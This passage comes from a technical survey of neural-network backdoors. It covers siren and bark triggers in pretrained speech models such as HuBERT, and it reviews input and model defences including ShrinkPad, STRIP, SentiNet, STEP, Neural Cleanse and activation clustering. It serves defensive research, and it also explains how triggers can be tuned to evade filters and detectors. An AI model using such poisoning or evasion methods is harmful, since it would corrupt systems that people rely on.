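The damage was nearly total in some tasks and partial in others. The siren raised the equal error rate to 31.3%, but the dog's bark raised it only to 15.6%. This rate is the error at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and guessing would give 50%. Results for WavLM were similar, with 98.7% of words wrong and speaker identification accuracy at 3.1%.

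The backdoor also lowered accuracy on recordings without a trigger in one task, speaker identification, from 81.9% in the clean model to 76.9% with the siren backdoor and 70.2% with the bark backdoor. A user who had the original model for comparison could notice the drop.

A short siren can spoil an entire transcript, including words spoken before or after it. Self-attention may explain this, because it processes each moment of a recording using information from every other moment. When Yun and colleagues attacked the convolutional layers that come before the transformer, the word error rate with the siren was only 14.3%, about the same as in a clean model. Those layers process a brief stretch of sound at a time, so they can't spread the siren's effect to the rest of the recording. But the evidence is not clear-cut, because attacking the third transformer layer also failed.

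Attacking the last layer ruined transcription but left speaker identification at 74.3%. Some downstream software combines the outputs of all the layers, and the earlier layers still held information about the speaker. A change at the fourth layer passes through all later layers.

Everyday sounds might activate the backdoor by accident, so Yun and colleagues also trained a version that needs a beep followed by a bark. The pair in that order gave 81.9% word errors, compared with 11.9% for the beep alone, 14.9% for the bark alone and 12.5% for the reverse order. The trigger could start at any time, but the order of its sounds still mattered.

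### FAB over the air

Yun and colleagues tested transcription with 204 recordings. An iPad played the speech one metre from a laptop's microphone. In the closest imitation of a real attack, a second loudspeaker played a one-second siren from the opposite side. The backdoored model got 82.7% of words wrong in this setup, compared with 80.7% when one loudspeaker played both the speech and the siren.

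The room caused a small part of this damage. Without the siren, the backdoored model had a word error rate of 16.6% on speech that was played and re-recorded. The siren also raised the clean model's error rate from 15.3% to about 25%, well above the 14.4% in edited files. The backdoor accounts for most of the remaining damage.

Yun and colleagues found that two loudspeakers did as much harm as one, whereas Zhang and colleagues found live speech clearly harder to attack. Yun and colleagues used an audible siren and recorded speech, and they counted any wrong word as damage, while Zhang and colleagues needed the network to output one particular label.

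### Attempts to remove the FAB backdoor

Fine-pruning, which deletes some of a network's neurons, weakened the backdoor but also made the model less accurate. Deleting 60% of the neurons cut the word error rate on recordings with the siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, but raised it on clean recordings from 11.4% to 23.4%. Yun and colleagues also tried deleting a share of each recording's frames. Removing 40% of them raised the error rate on clean recordings to 83.2% and did nothing to stop the attack, probably because more than half of the siren remained.

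Long retraining on clean speech worked better. The standard setup, in which the user retrains HuBERT for transcription with 10 hours of labelled speech and 25,000 updates, does not remove the backdoor. With 80,000 larger updates and at least 80 hours of speech, the word error rate with the siren playing fell below 20%, but this took almost 13 times as much training. An attacker who used 200 hours of speech instead of 100 could partly offset this, but only against users with up to about 60 hours.

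This remedy is less practical for the other eight tasks because they have less labelled data and users do not usually retrain the whole model for them. Many users choose a general-purpose model to avoid that work.

### Loudness, distance and overlap

A position-independent trigger still has to be loud enough. In live tests by Lan and colleagues, raising the trigger's volume from 45 to 50 decibels increased its success rate from 58% to 80%, and raising it further added less. The laboratory's background noise was about 38 decibels, so the quietest trigger was about 7 decibels louder.

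The trigger's margin over the background noise seems to matter as much as its volume. In a restaurant with 50 decibels of noise, a 55-decibel trigger, only 5 decibels above the background, succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. This was close to the rate for the quietest trigger in the laboratory, though the comparison is rough because the restaurant tests used edited files from one loudspeaker. The noise also lowered clean accuracy to between 69% and 73%. In one laboratory test, adding recorded background noise during the trigger's design and poisoning raised attack success by 8 percentage points and clean accuracy by 7.

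A trigger's loudness, like its position, can differ between training and attack. Yun and colleagues trained one backdoor with a siren 10 decibels below the speech. It caused a word error rate of 98.4% at that level and 93.1% with the siren 15 decibels below the speech, but only 53.7% at 20 decibels below. A backdoor trained with the siren 20 decibels below the speech caused 93.4% at that level and 88.2% at 10 decibels below. An attacker who expects the trigger to arrive faintly can therefore train with a faint one, although the backdoor then causes somewhat fewer errors when the trigger is loud.

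A louder trigger is also easier for people to notice. Lan and colleagues asked 20 volunteers whether recordings sounded clean or suspicious. The volunteers called 78% of unaltered recordings clean, compared with 68% of those with the trigger noise at its usual level and 32% of those with the noise 10 decibels louder.

Distance matters mainly because it reduces loudness. In the open, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a trigger that measures 55 decibels at one metre measures 49 at two metres and 43 at four. Indoors, echoes slow this loss by adding energy, but they also distort the sound. Lan and colleagues tested distances from half a metre to four metres and found that success declined with distance, especially in the restaurant. Success exceeded 80% in the laboratory and 60% in the restaurant only at distances of up to one metre. Zhang and colleagues found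 almost no difference between one and two metres. In their tests with live speech, playing white noise at 55 decibels near the trigger's loudspeaker lowered success from about 75% to between 63% and 67%.

Finally, the trigger has to fall inside the recording. Suppose that a trigger of length l plays once and overlaps a recording of length n, and that every such starting time is equally likely. The chance that the whole trigger fits is

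(n − l)/(n + l)

If a trigger is played at a random time and overlaps a one-second recording, the chance that the recording contains all of it is 82% for a 0.1-second trigger and 33% for the half-second noise of Lan and colleagues. The chance is also 82% for a one-second siren and a ten-second request. Shorter triggers fit more often but give the network less to detect.

Even a trigger that fits may not reach the network, because some software deletes the parts of a recording that contain no speech. *You Are the Trigger* notes that this deletion can mitigate an attack on Whisper that uses environmental sounds. A trigger played while someone is talking should be harder to delete, but the network must still be able to detect it under the speech.

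## Defences that alter or test each input

If a network responds to a trigger patch only in one corner of an image, software can disable the trigger by moving the patch before the network receives the image. The software can transform every image in the same way, so the user doesn't need to know whether a trigger exists.

In 2020 Li and colleagues proposed two defences that alter each input. The first, Flip, mirrors each image left to right. The second, ShrinkPad, shrinks each image by a few pixels, then pads its edges at random with black pixels to restore its size. Neither requires retraining, clean data or access to the model's weights.

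### Flipping and shrinking

Li and colleagues tested both defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network and trigger | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, corner patch | 100% (91.9%) | 1.1% (91.0%) | 1.6% (87.6%) |
| VGG-19, faint corner patch | 100% (91.5%) | 0.9% (91.1%) | 1.8% (88.3%) |
| VGG-19, clean-label attack | 95.6% (91.3%) | 95.7% (90.5%) | 3.7% (87.5%) |
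| ResNet-34, corner patch | 100% (94.1%) | 0.8% (93.6%) | 1.5% (91.4%) |
| ResNet-34, faint corner patch | 100% (93.1%) | 0.8% (92.8%) | 1.8% (90.6%) |
| ResNet-34, clean-label attack | 98.7% (93.1%) | 98.8% (92.3%) | 4.8% (89.9%) |

Flipping reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and ShrinkPad reduced it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Li and colleagues call the second attack "blended", but its trigger is the same 3 by 3 patch at 20% strength, not a picture over the whole frame.

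They also tested one trigger that covers the whole frame, a pattern optimised to mislead a clean network. Flipping cut its success rate from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and ShrinkPad cut it to 12.4% and 6.2%. Noise and colour changes, which leave the trigger in place, had little effect on any of the three attacks in the table.

Most of ShrinkPad's effect can be explained by how it moves and shrinks the patch. When it shrinks a 32-pixel image to 28 pixels, the patch can end up in 25 places (five rows by five columns). Only one of these returns the patch to the bottom-right corner, and even there it is about 2.6 pixels wide instead of 3. In 21 of the 25 places, the patch is at least 2 pixels from the corner horizontally, vertically or both.

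If the patch worked only when it was back in the corner, it would succeed 4% of the time. The measured success rate on VGG-19 was lower, at 1.6%, and ordinary classification errors could account for nearly all of it. The network misclassified 12.4% of clean images after shrinking, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive about 1.4%.

The attack succeeds more often when the image is shrunk less. An image shrunk by 2 pixels can be placed in only nine positions. The patch is in its original corner in one of them (11%) and at most one pixel away in four (44%). The corner patch succeeded 22.7% of the time on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34, so it probably worked in its original position and sometimes one pixel away.

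### Why flipping failed against the clean-label attack

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of flipping to the symmetry of the clean-label trigger, which follows the four-corner design in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. If S stamps a symmetrical trigger on an image x, then

flip(S(x)) = S(flip(x))

Mirroring a triggered picture of a cat therefore gives the same result as stamping the trigger on a mirrored picture of the cat. The network should still respond to the trigger, so flipping should barely change the attack's success rate. The rate changed by 0.1 percentage points on both networks.

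The other results rule out two alternative explanations. The clean-label trigger was faint, at 25% strength, but faintness does not explain the result, because flipping defeated an even fainter patch in one corner. ShrinkPad stopped the clean-label trigger, so the trigger does not work at every position. The clean-label attack also differed from the others in its labels and poisoning rate, so the most direct test would be to flip a clean-label trigger that occupies only one corner. Li and colleagues did not run that test, but symmetry closely predicts the observed result, and the differences in labels and poisoning rate give no reason to expect it.

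### Retests from 2025 and 2026

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested ShrinkPad against ten attacks and reported much worse results. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 69.6%, and the attacks still succeeded 39.0% of the time on average. An attack using a 6 by 6 patch succeeded 49.5% of the time.

The larger patch may explain part of the difference. A 4-pixel ShrinkPad can put the shrunken image in 25 places, and in 16 of them a 3 by 3 patch no longer overlaps its old position, whereas a 6 by 6 patch always overlaps by at least 2 pixels in each direction. The loss of accuracy suggests that the shrink was stronger than in 2020, or that the networks had seen fewer shifted images in training.

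Full-image triggers varied widely in how often they worked after ShrinkPad. Sinusoidal stripes succeeded only 0.1% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation that a small sideways shift nearly inverts them, although ShrinkPad also changes their spacing. The warp from *WaNet* succeeded 59.2% of the time, which fits the evidence that it tolerates some misalignment. A trigger made of low frequencies, which change slowly across the image, succeeded 96.8% of the time.

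On the other two datasets, ShrinkPad reduced average clean accuracy to 28.1% for pictures of clothing and 8.2% for traffic signs, too low for the attack success rates to be meaningful. One attack on the clothing pictures succeeded 100% of the time while clean accuracy was 7.0%, so the network was probably giving the target label to nearly every padded image, with or without a trigger.

Miah and Bi's own defence blurs the trigger but leaves it in place. It shrinks the image, then uses a pretrained network to enlarge it and fill in plausible detail. If the label doesn't change, the defence removes one band of frequencies at a time. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success to 7.2% and kept clean accuracy at 88.2%. On traffic signs, however, the patch still succeeded 54.4% of the time. Training the trigger in many positions would help an attacker little against this defence, but training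 it with blur might help.

*REFINE* (2025) found that stronger transformations remove more of the attack but also distort the features the network needs. According to the paper, this trade-off arises because the network's outputs keep their original meanings. The altered image must therefore lose its trigger and still get the right label from the same network.

An attacker can also train the trigger on transformed images, as Li and colleagues did. All three of their attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time after a 4-pixel ShrinkPad. The user can shrink images further than the attacker did in training, but doesn't know how far that is, and each additional pixel of shrinking is likely to reduce accuracy.

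None of Miah and Bi's ten attacks was designed to work in many positions. *Lilith* (2026) comes closer, with a backdoor that responds to a family of related triggers instead of one exact pattern. The attack's success rate stayed high after flipping, resizing, compression, added noise and partial covering of the image. Defences that alter the input generally weakened the attack less than defences that alter the model. These tests cover changes in appearance and some movement, but they don't measure success at every position.

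### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for triggered inputs instead of disabling the trigger. It relies on most triggers working on almost any image. Blending a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck should make a network's prediction uncertain, but if the cat picture carries a trigger, the network may still give the target label with confidence.

For each incoming image, the software makes N copies and blends each with a different clean image. It then computes

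H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for copy n. H is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A copy split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and one split 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. The software flags the image if H is below a threshold, which the user sets from clean images so that, for example, 1% of them cause false alarms.

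The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each copy, so H would be low even if the network confidently gave every copy a different label. In practice, blending clean images made the networks' predictions uncertain.

Gao and colleagues tested each trigger on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 copies of each image. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% for a nine-pixel square on handwritten digits, although they write that the miss rate is always below 1% at that false-alarm rate. Ten copies were enough on traffic signs, and processing them took 6.1 milliseconds, against 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

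The trigger's size made little difference to whether it could be detected. A Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image at 30% strength was still detectable, but only just, as the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.0035 and the highest among triggered images was 0.0024. With a small patch as the trigger, the lowest clean entropy was 0.029 and the highest triggered entropy was less than 10⁻⁸.

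STRIP is less suited to triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a trigger to turn seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "horse". It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending can make a cat look less like a cat, and the trigger may then stop working, so the predicted label can change as it would for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a user without examples of triggered images could not tell where to set the threshold. STRIP also did poorly against the scarves and other worn objects that Wenger and colleagues tested as triggers.

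### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, cut out the part of an image that decides its label and check whether it has the same effect on other images. The procedure has four steps:

1. A method called Grad-CAM maps which regions raised the score of the predicted label. The software keeps every region with at least 15% of the map's highest value.
2. The software finds other labels that parts of the image suggest, and removes the regions that support them. For a face with a trigger in the corner, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
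3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many receive the original image's label.
4. It repeats the test with the region's content replaced by random noise, and records the network's average confidence.

The noise test is needed because any large cut-out can cause mistakes by covering the object beneath it. A trigger should change many labels, while noise of the same shape should leave the network's confidence high. The software estimates the usual range of both measurements from clean images and flags anything outside it.

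Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the trigger that Liu, Ma and colleagues had optimised in 2018 for a face-recognition network. The trigger succeeded on 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 365 of those, with one false alarm among 400 clean images. SentiNet did less well on the road-sign network from *BadNets*, where it detected 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser maps, which tend to include part of the sign along with the sticker.

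The SentiNet paper also tests printed patches that are not backdoor triggers, since they fool a clean network. SentiNet detected 98.5% of the patches that fooled the network when they covered about a quarter of the image at random positions. In a video of a banana next to a printed patch, it flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without it. These results show that SentiNet can find an object that determines the network's output even when the object's position changes.

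*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) extends the idea of finding and removing a region to other kinds of trigger. Its method divides the image into meaningful parts, picks out suspicious ones and fills them in. The paper reports better protection than ShrinkPad against small, large, blended and scattered triggers.

### Correcting the label instead of rejecting the image

STRIP and SentiNet only flag an image. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, point out that a car can't ignore a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on it, so it still needs the right label. Their method subtracts the trigger's effect inside the network:

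h̃ = h − αb

Here h is the list of values that one layer produces for the image, b is the average change that the trigger causes in that list, and α sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. In a test with seven attacks, Ahlers and colleagues calculated b from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. When they corrected the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within 1% of clean accuracy in more than half of the cases. The correction worked least well on triggers computed separately for each image, where accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

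That test is a best case, because it used the actual trigger to calculate the correction. The method may also depend on position, because the values in a convolutional layer are arranged by location. A correction calculated for a patch in one corner would probably not work on the same patch elsewhere.

### What the image defences presume

| Defence | Size of the trigger | Strength | Location | Designs that escape |
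|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Any | Any | Different after mirroring | Symmetrical triggers; triggers trained on flipped images |
| ShrinkPad | Small compared with the shift | Any | Fixed to within a pixel or two | Triggers trained on shifts at least as large; smooth full-image patterns |
| STRIP | Any | Survives blending | Any | Triggers tied to certain classes or to a single image |
| SentiNet | Small, in one or a few pieces | Decides the label by itself | Any | Overlays, stripes and warps; triggers tied to a single image |

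STRIP blends images without shifting their pixels, and SentiNet pastes the suspicious region at its original coordinates, so a static trigger stays in the one place where it works. This helps both defences detect it. A patch trained to work anywhere can defeat ShrinkPad, but its flexibility gives it no obvious advantage against STRIP or SentiNet.

Abbasi and colleagues warn in their survey that triggers made to withstand transformations can evade defences used at prediction time, including detectors that perturb the input. This warning applies more to ShrinkPad than to STRIP, because a trigger that withstands more changes should also withstand blending better, and STRIP detects triggers that still work after blending.

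### Delaying and filtering a recording

The closest equivalent to ShrinkPad for sound is a short delay. A bird chirp that Shi and colleagues placed at a fixed offset during training lost nearly all its effect when it started 50 milliseconds late. Software that adds a little silence at the start of each recording might therefore disable it. The delay would have to vary, because an attacker who edits the file could allow for a constant one. Shi and colleagues were testing an attack, so their result doesn't show how much such a defence would reduce accuracy on clean recordings.

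Delaying the audio is unlikely to stop triggers trained at random offsets, such as FlowMur's noise and FAB's siren, or triggers that play throughout the recording. It also does not stop a trigger that is a property of the speech itself. The phase trigger in *GDBACK* succeeded almost as often after an 80-millisecond shift.

*Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) cites earlier work in which a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, made ultrasonic triggers harmless. Speech recognition doesn't need those frequencies, so removing them has little effect on it. The paper also describes an attack that gets around such filters. The attacker plays ultrasound that the microphone converts into lower-frequency sound before software can filter it out, and trains the backdoor on the converted sound.

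Filters are much less useful against triggers that share the frequencies of speech, including whistles, sirens and the inaudible pattern of Zhang and colleagues, because removing these triggers would also remove part of the speech. In *You Are the Trigger*, limiting recordings to the telephone frequency range weakened the speaker's-voice trigger, but the trigger still worked about half the time. In the same paper, disguising the speaker's voice before transcription made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who prepared for the disguise could evade it.

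### Deleting everything except speech

A voice activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and software can then delete the rest. Bartolini and colleagues tested this defence on the smallest version of Whisper, fine-tuned on spoken commands for a robot. Their triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. Each trigger added a phrase such as "shut down" to the transcript. In the poisoned recordings, the sound came just before or just after the speech. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time when the sound was next to speech.

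The defence used a detector called Silero, which divides a recording into pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores how likely each is to be speech. Bartolini and colleagues first lowered the volume, because this reduced the scores of other sounds more than those of speech. They then deleted every piece that scored below a threshold and restored the volume.

This almost eliminated the finger-snap and hydraulic-lift triggers. It worked least well against a car horn placed after speech, which still succeeded about 60% of the time, down from about 90%. Silero's score for each piece depends on the pieces before it, and Bartolini and colleagues suggest that a long sentence therefore makes a sudden sound after it seem more like speech. The horn was easier to remove when it came first, so the defence depends on timing too.

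Deleting more of the recording stopped more attacks but also removed parts of words. Without the defence, the model got about 1% of words wrong. The strictest settings raised this to as much as 9.5%, and the setting Bartolini and colleagues recommend raised it to 4%.

Bartolini and colleagues found that triggers played over unintelligible background talk were among the hardest to remove, but they did not test triggers played during clear speech. Triggers that consist of a change in pitch, speed, accent or room acoustics are not removed, because they are part of the speech itself.

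The researchers who designed the padding attack reported that Silero and a second detector did not stop it, even though silent padding at the end of a recording should be easy to delete. Bartolini and colleagues object that those tests apparently used only the default settings. The padding may also have been too short for the detectors to identify, since it lasts 37.5 milliseconds, barely longer than one of the pieces of audio Silero processes, and comes right after speech.

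### STEP

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, combine two tests that look for opposite signs of a trigger. The first resembles STRIP and mixes the recording x with another person's speech:

x′ = αx + (1 − α)x_other

The software does this at three values of α, using five other recordings at each value, and counts how often the label changes. A trigger such as an added tone tends to keep its effect, so the label changes less often than usual.

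The second test makes 11 changes that leave the words and speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echoes, removing high frequencies and changing the speed. A clean recording should usually keep its label, but a trigger that depends on exact acoustic details may stop working, and then the label changes back. None of the changes is a plain delay, although changing the speed also shifts the timing of every later sound.

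Together the two tests need 26 extra predictions per recording. The software needs only the label each time, not the probabilities that STRIP uses. For each test, a detector learns the normal pattern from clean recordings and gives the new recording a score, s_mix or s_distort, for how unusual it is. The final score is

s = (1 − β)s_distort + βs_mix

The weight β gives more influence to whichever score varies less on clean recordings. For example, if the variance is 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for distortion, β is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8.

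Wang and colleagues tested STEP on a network that recognised 251 speakers, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Higher pitch with a hidden sound | 14.5% | 8.5% |
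| Audio effect on the whole recording | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Room echoes | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

STEP's two tests make up for each other's weaknesses. With mixing alone, the error rate was 0.9% for the audible tone but 43.9% for room echoes, close to guessing. With distortion alone, it was 17.5% for the tone and 6.6% for the echoes.

A third detector, NEO, replaces random 100-millisecond sections of a recording with noise to see whether the label changes. It did no better than chance against any of the seven triggers. Wang and colleagues explain that hiding one short section can't remove a change to the whole recording. This explains why NEO failed on the echoes and the emotional voice, but not why it failed on the environmental sound, which may have lasted longer than the hidden section.

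STEP worked about as well on a second speaker-recognition network and on a similar network that recognised single words. On two simpler word-recognition networks, the average error rate rose to 10.6% and 11.7%. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings aloud in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every successful attack, but the test included no clean recordings, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate in that room.

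Even the main result would be inconvenient in daily use, because at an error rate of 4.5% a device would reject about 45 of every 1,000 clean recordings. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

None of the seven attacks trains its trigger to work at any offset. The mixing test would probably detect a trigger that was trained this way, since it would have to be strong enough to work over different parts of the speech. The distortion test might not detect it, especially if the attacker had also trained with simulated echoes and noise.

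Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger could not easily evade both tests, because one that survives distortion should also stand out when mixed with other speech. A person's natural voice may be an exception, because it remains recognisable through mild noise but becomes harder to identify when someone else is talking, as also happens with a clean recording. Wang and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

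## Defences that examine the model or its training data

A user who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor before deploying it, instead of checking every input as it arrives. A user who also has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, remove them and retrain the model. Some of these methods look for a trigger that stays in one place, while others examine activity inside the network and ignore the trigger's position.

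### How Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger

A backdoor trigger of just 16 pixels can make a network classify every digit as a 7. In a clean network, a single change that has this effect on every image usually has to cover far more pixels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors. The user needs the network and some correctly labelled clean images, but no example of the trigger.

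The software treats each label in turn as a possible target. It uses the stamping formula x′ = (1 − a)x + at, but now both the mask a and the trigger t are unknown. For the label y_t, it looks for the a and t that minimise

Σ ℓ(f((1 − a)x + at), y_t) + λ|a|

The sum is over the clean images x, and |a| is the total of the mask's values. If the mask contains only 0s and 1s, |a| is the number of pixels it covers. The first term falls as more images receive the label y_t, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The software adjusts λ during the search so that the final trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

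The search gives one mask size per label. The software then scores each label by how far its mask size is from the median:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × D)

D is the median of these distances. The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes are normally distributed. The software flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median mask size and its score is above 2.

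Suppose that the search on a digit network gives these results:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 84 | 62 | 91 | 75 | 80 | 97 | 70 | 12 | 88 | 78 |
| Distance from median | 5 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 9 | 67 | 9 | 1 |

The median size is 79 and D is 9. Label 7 scores 67/(1.4826 × 9) ≈ 5.0, so the software flags it. Label 1 has the next smallest mask but scores only 1.3. With these numbers, a mask has to be smaller than about 52 to be flagged.

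Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two came from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* and had triggers covering 7%. All six networks scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. The method also flagged some labels without a backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face-recognition network. For the white squares, the recovered triggers appeared in the correct corner. On handwritten digits, the planted square covered 16 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 12.

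### What a single mask can miss

Neither a nor t depends on the image x, so the same pattern in the same place has to work on every image. The search therefore assumes a static trigger and may not find a small mask for other kinds of trigger.

A whole-image trigger can require a mask too large to stand out as unusually small. On 32 by 32 traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could detect square triggers only up to 14 by 14 pixels, a mask size of 196. A picture blended over the whole image at 20% strength has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 205, so it would be near that limit unless a smaller part of the picture also activated the backdoor. The limit varies between tasks, and the largest detectable square covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for faces.

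The colours a warp produces depend on the picture, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues criticised existing recovery methods for assuming static patterns, and reported that these methods miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Abbasi and colleagues write that recovery tools work on reusable patches but struggle with triggers computed separately for each image.

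Changing a trigger's position should not by itself hide it from this search. A patch that works anywhere also works in the top-left corner, so a small mask there would be enough. But the search requires a success rate above 99% at one position. If the patch succeeds only 90% of the time at each position, the search has to enlarge the mask or find a stronger pattern.

Comparing mask sizes also fails when many labels have a backdoor, as in the attacks by Salem and colleagues. If all ten masks in the example above had sizes between 10 and 14, none would be unusually small. Wang and colleagues found that detection on traffic signs became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The search still recovered the triggers, but comparing their sizes no longer identified them as suspicious.

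### The TrojAI framework's digit networks

In 2020, Karra and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored digit networks, and it flagged only about 18% of them. It flagged 19.6% of the networks with triggers in a fixed place and 14.1% of those with triggers placed at random. The trigger's shape made a similar difference, with 20.6% flagged for one shape and 13.2% for the other.

The method also missed about four in five of the fixed triggers, so random placement cannot be the main reason for the low rate. A more likely reason is that these triggers changed only 4s into 5s, while the standard search looks for a change that turns every digit into a 5.

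Wang and colleagues had already proposed a modification for this case that searches for a separate trigger for each pair of original and target labels. Ten digits then require 90 searches instead of ten. The modification detected a backdoor between one pair of digits in Wang and colleagues' own test, but Karra and colleagues do not mention using it. They also tested only backdoored networks, so their results don't show how often the method would have flagged clean ones.

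### Spectral signatures

A user with the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For each training image, they record a list of numbers, r, from one of the network's last layers. They then take all the images with the same label and find the direction v in which their lists vary most. Each image's score is

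((r − r̄) · v)²

where r̄ is the average list for that label. If 95 clean images are at 0 along v and five poisoned ones are at 10, the average is 0.5. The clean images then score 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The user removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the user expects, so some clean images go too.

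The method works if the poisoned images are far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold along v separates nearly all of both groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here the two μ's are the groups' average lists, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label. To meet this condition, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart at ε = 10%, and about 11σ apart at 5% because a smaller group has less influence on the direction v. The condition is sufficient, so the method may also work when the groups are closer.

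On CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes, at a position chosen randomly for each attack. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after removal in the main results. With 250, the number remaining depended on how well the network had learned the trigger. None remained when the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, but 57 remained when it succeeded only 74% of the time. Even then, retraining reduced the success rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

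The score does not use the trigger's position, and the method still worked when data augmentation flipped and shifted the trigger during training. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, even when the researchers turned augmentation off so that the trigger never moved. The method depends instead on the network responding strongly to the trigger. Placing the trigger at random positions in a small number of images might therefore weaken the signature, but it would also weaken the backdoor.

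An attacker can avoid leaving a signature by making the poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested such an attack with 100 poisoned images. The defence flagged 135 images per test, but for most pairs of classes none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

### Activation clustering

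A network may give a stop sign with a sticker the same label as an ordinary speed-limit sign, but it arrives at that label differently. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to separate the two kinds of image. The method records the activity of the last hidden layer for every training image, reduces each recording to ten numbers, and divides the images in each class into two clusters.

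The clustering method always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so the user has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70% to 30%. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually contained about 15% of the images.

In a slower but more reliable check, the user trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images left out. The user divides the number of these images that receive their original label by the number that receive the most common other label. If the new network classifies 90 images labelled as speed-limit signs as stop signs and five as speed-limit signs, the result is 5/90 ≈ 0.06. By default, a value below 1 means the cluster is poisoned.

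On handwritten digits with a poisoning rate of 10%, clustering the model's activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, even though the trigger was always in the bottom-right corner. The activation method also sorted every example correctly on traffic signs with a sticker and film reviews with a planted signature. Like spectral signatures, it does not use the trigger's position.

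Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because a poisoned image still resembles its original class. If so, there is less reason to expect it to work against clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images already belong to the target class. Faint triggers can also cause difficulty. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Clustering and spectral signatures both did poorly on the worn objects Wenger and colleagues photographed.

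### Fine-pruning

A user without the training data can try to remove the backdoor from the network itself. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that some units respond to the trigger but are idle on clean inputs. The user runs clean examples through the network, measures the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and removes the least active units first. The user stops when accuracy on clean inputs drops below a chosen limit, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

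The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, added noise | 77% | 43.5% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 35% | 28.8% |

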